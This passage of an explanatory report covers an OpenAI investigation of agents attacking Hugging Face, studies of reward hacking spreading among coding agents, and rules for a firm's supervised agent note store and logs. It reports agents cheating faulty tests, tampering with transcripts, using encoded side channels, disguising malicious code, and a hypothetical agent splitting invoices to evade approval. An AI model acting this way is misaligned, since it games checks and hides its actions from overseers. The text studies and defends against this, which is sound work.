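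AI agents therefore did most of the reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's report did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analyst suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

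Agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so the records were not fully reliable. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were all obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler changes. OpenAI states that the tampering it observed never affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts conflict unless they refer to different logs. Agents also edited log files in their own workspaces, but this did not affect the transcripts, because a separate system recorded those.

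### How an accepted cheat spreads

Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, more than 90% of the agents on the board joined it. One agent reasoned that its task was impossible and noted "peers doing it". The incident alone cannot show how much the agents influenced each other, because so many had the same reason to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

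Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. Getting code past the faulty test counted as cheating. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Software labelled each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise.

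When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted in the record, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents seem to have treated the "accepted" label as permission. When agents working alone were told that code passing the tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such statement, 4 cheated.

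But a cheat in the record also shows other agents a method that works, which may be why rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating in one experiment. An AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. After it first cheated, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so the planted agent did not cause all the cheating.

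Honest agents could slow the spread, but how they gave their warning made a large difference:

| What the agents also saw | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest teammate's note in the record that it had stopped work | 96% | 93% |
| One warning in the team chat about an unlabelled cheat | 64% | 21% |
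| Two warnings in the team chat about an unlabelled cheat | 76% | 2.5% |
| Warnings from honest agents in the networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |

After a chat warning, 82% of agents still cheated when the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A warning about a bad practice should therefore reach other agents before any system marks the practice as successful.

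The habit of cheating did not pass easily through written notes. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When fresh agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had not. Stored examples of finished work may therefore be riskier than handover summaries.

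These results come mainly from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and from problems with a single faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also found that cheating passes between coding agents outside Vaid's setup, and that agents running on small open models can induce it in stronger commercial ones (*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, 2026).

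Something similar could happen at the pump firm. Suppose a buyer has to approve every payment above £5,000. An instance splits a £9,000 invoice into two payments of £4,500, and both go through. It then saves a note: "Split large invoices to avoid waiting. Accepted." "Accepted" means only that the payment software let the two amounts through, but a later instance may think the firm approves of the method. The software should record such payments as "paid" and use "approved" only for what a person has approved. If a buyer finds the note, the firm should quarantine it as well as mark it as wrong, since marking it may not be enough. However, Vaid did not test whether removing a cheat stops it from spreading.

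### Rules for a store that people can supervise

The pump firm should list the channels where its instances may leave text for each other, and investigate any messages they exchange elsewhere. Closing an unapproved channel is not enough, since OpenAI's agents soon built another. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this habit carried over to improvised channels. The firm could give its agents an approved place to ask for help, and search shared folders, draft emails and comment fields for messages between instances. Nobody has shown that an approved channel would have prevented the board, because OpenAI intended these agents to have none.

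Notes in the approved channels should be in plain language. The message that opened the July board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Other agents seemed to understand such messages immediately, but the investigators often needed a lot of context. Most of the board's 1.2 million entries were fragments of encoded files. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489, but opened far fewer. The firm's software can reject encoded text and compressed files. To test whether the remaining notes are readable, a buyer who does not know the cases can read ten of them and say what an instance is supposed to do in response to each.

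Software should copy every note, and every later change to it, to an append-only log that no agent can write to or administer. The program that makes the copies must also run where agents cannot change it, or the log may faithfully preserve a false record. To make later changes visible, the software can give each entry $e_i$ a fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$

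Here $H$ is a function that turns any text into a short code, and $\|$ joins two texts. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. The firm can send each night's last fingerprint to an outside auditor. An intruder who recalculates the whole chain then still cannot hide the change. Like a signature, the fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the entry since it was written.

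A serious warning has to reach a person without waiting for the next audit. The firm could send an alert when an agent writes a note about a changed bank account, a leaked password, an agent working around a check, or messages outside the approved channels. Each agent also needs a simple way to raise an alarm, with instructions to use it even when the problem is outside its task. That would address the reasons some of OpenAI's agents gave for staying silent, but it might not have changed the behaviour of agents determined to cheat. Software should therefore also raise alerts from the logs.

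A named buyer, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should answer these alerts. The June alert at OpenAI reached people, who then let the test continue. Under stricter rules set since then, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also defining who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it.

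OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and the June alert shows that detection does not guarantee a good decision. The pump firm can test its own process with an occasional false alert to see how long the buyer takes to respond and whether the payment stops.

A person should approve a note before it becomes a standing rule for all instances. Mira's promise to refuse a researcher's requests was sensible, but Mira's owner never approved it. The rule about splitting invoices would be harmful. The approval screen should show the rule's exact wording, the events that led to it and the situations it would cover. Silence should never count as consent. One agent on the OpenAI board announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

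### Volume, privacy and delay

The most obvious objection is that nobody has time to read the notes. Suppose the pump firm's agents write 20,000 a month. A buyer could answer the alerts and read a random sample of the rest. If a share $p$ of the notes has some problem, the chance that a sample of $n$ includes at least one of them is approximately

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A sample of 300 notes has a 95% chance of including an example of a problem that affects 1% of notes. Reading the sample takes five hours a month at one minute per note. But if only one note among the 20,000 is dangerous, the same sample has a 1.5% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore good for finding bad habits, but rare and serious events need alerts.

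An AI reviewer can read the rest, provided that someone checks its work. The firm should use a different model from the one that wrote the notes, since the same model may share the writer's assumptions. The reviewer should link every finding to the original text, and its instructions should include a rule that approval from another agent does not count as permission. The firm can find out how many bad notes the reviewer misses by including it in the planted-note test of its other defences.

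Privacy is a harder problem, because a complete copy of the notes puts supplier prices, employees' names and unproven accusations in one place. Steptoe points out that in the United States, the other side in a lawsuit can demand agents' notes like any other document. The notes may then show what a company knew, and when. A firm might therefore keep as little as possible, but it would lose the evidence it needs to reconstruct an attack or clear a wrongly accused supplier.

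It is better to limit who can read the full copy, record each time someone does, and set a date for deleting it. Outside auditors can work on the firm's premises instead of taking the data away. The METR and Redwood investigators read unredacted transcripts on site at OpenAI, but OpenAI limited how much of the agents' reasoning they could publish and removed some technical details. This protects secrets, but the public has to trust that the omissions do not matter. The investigators stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

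Human approval also takes time, and Vaid's results show that a late warning may achieve little. The firm can avoid most of the delay by deciding whether a note needs approval based on what it would change. A note that only adds a check, such as the Tarn Valley warning, can take effect immediately and expire unless a buyer renews it. A note that removes a check, excludes a supplier or gives agents new permissions should wait for approval. An attacker could still use false warnings to slow the firm's payments, so the buyer should review the temporary notes every day.

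### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The law will also require logs for some systems. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on the market, and oversee it in use. Companies that supply or use such systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

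These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

The pump firm's purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, because ordinary purchasing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the firm also used an agent to choose between job applicants, that agent would probably be high-risk. The firm should check each agent's use separately, even if all of them share one store. The GDPR's rules on personal data already apply, whether or not an agent is high-risk.

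Article 12 requires a system to record events, but it does not require a buyer to read a warning or answer it within an hour, so compliance alone would not make the notes useful to overseers. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of real oversight. The firm should therefore also log who received each alert, what they could see, what they decided and when. If a payment goes wrong, the firm can then find out whether the agents failed to warn anyone or a person failed to act.
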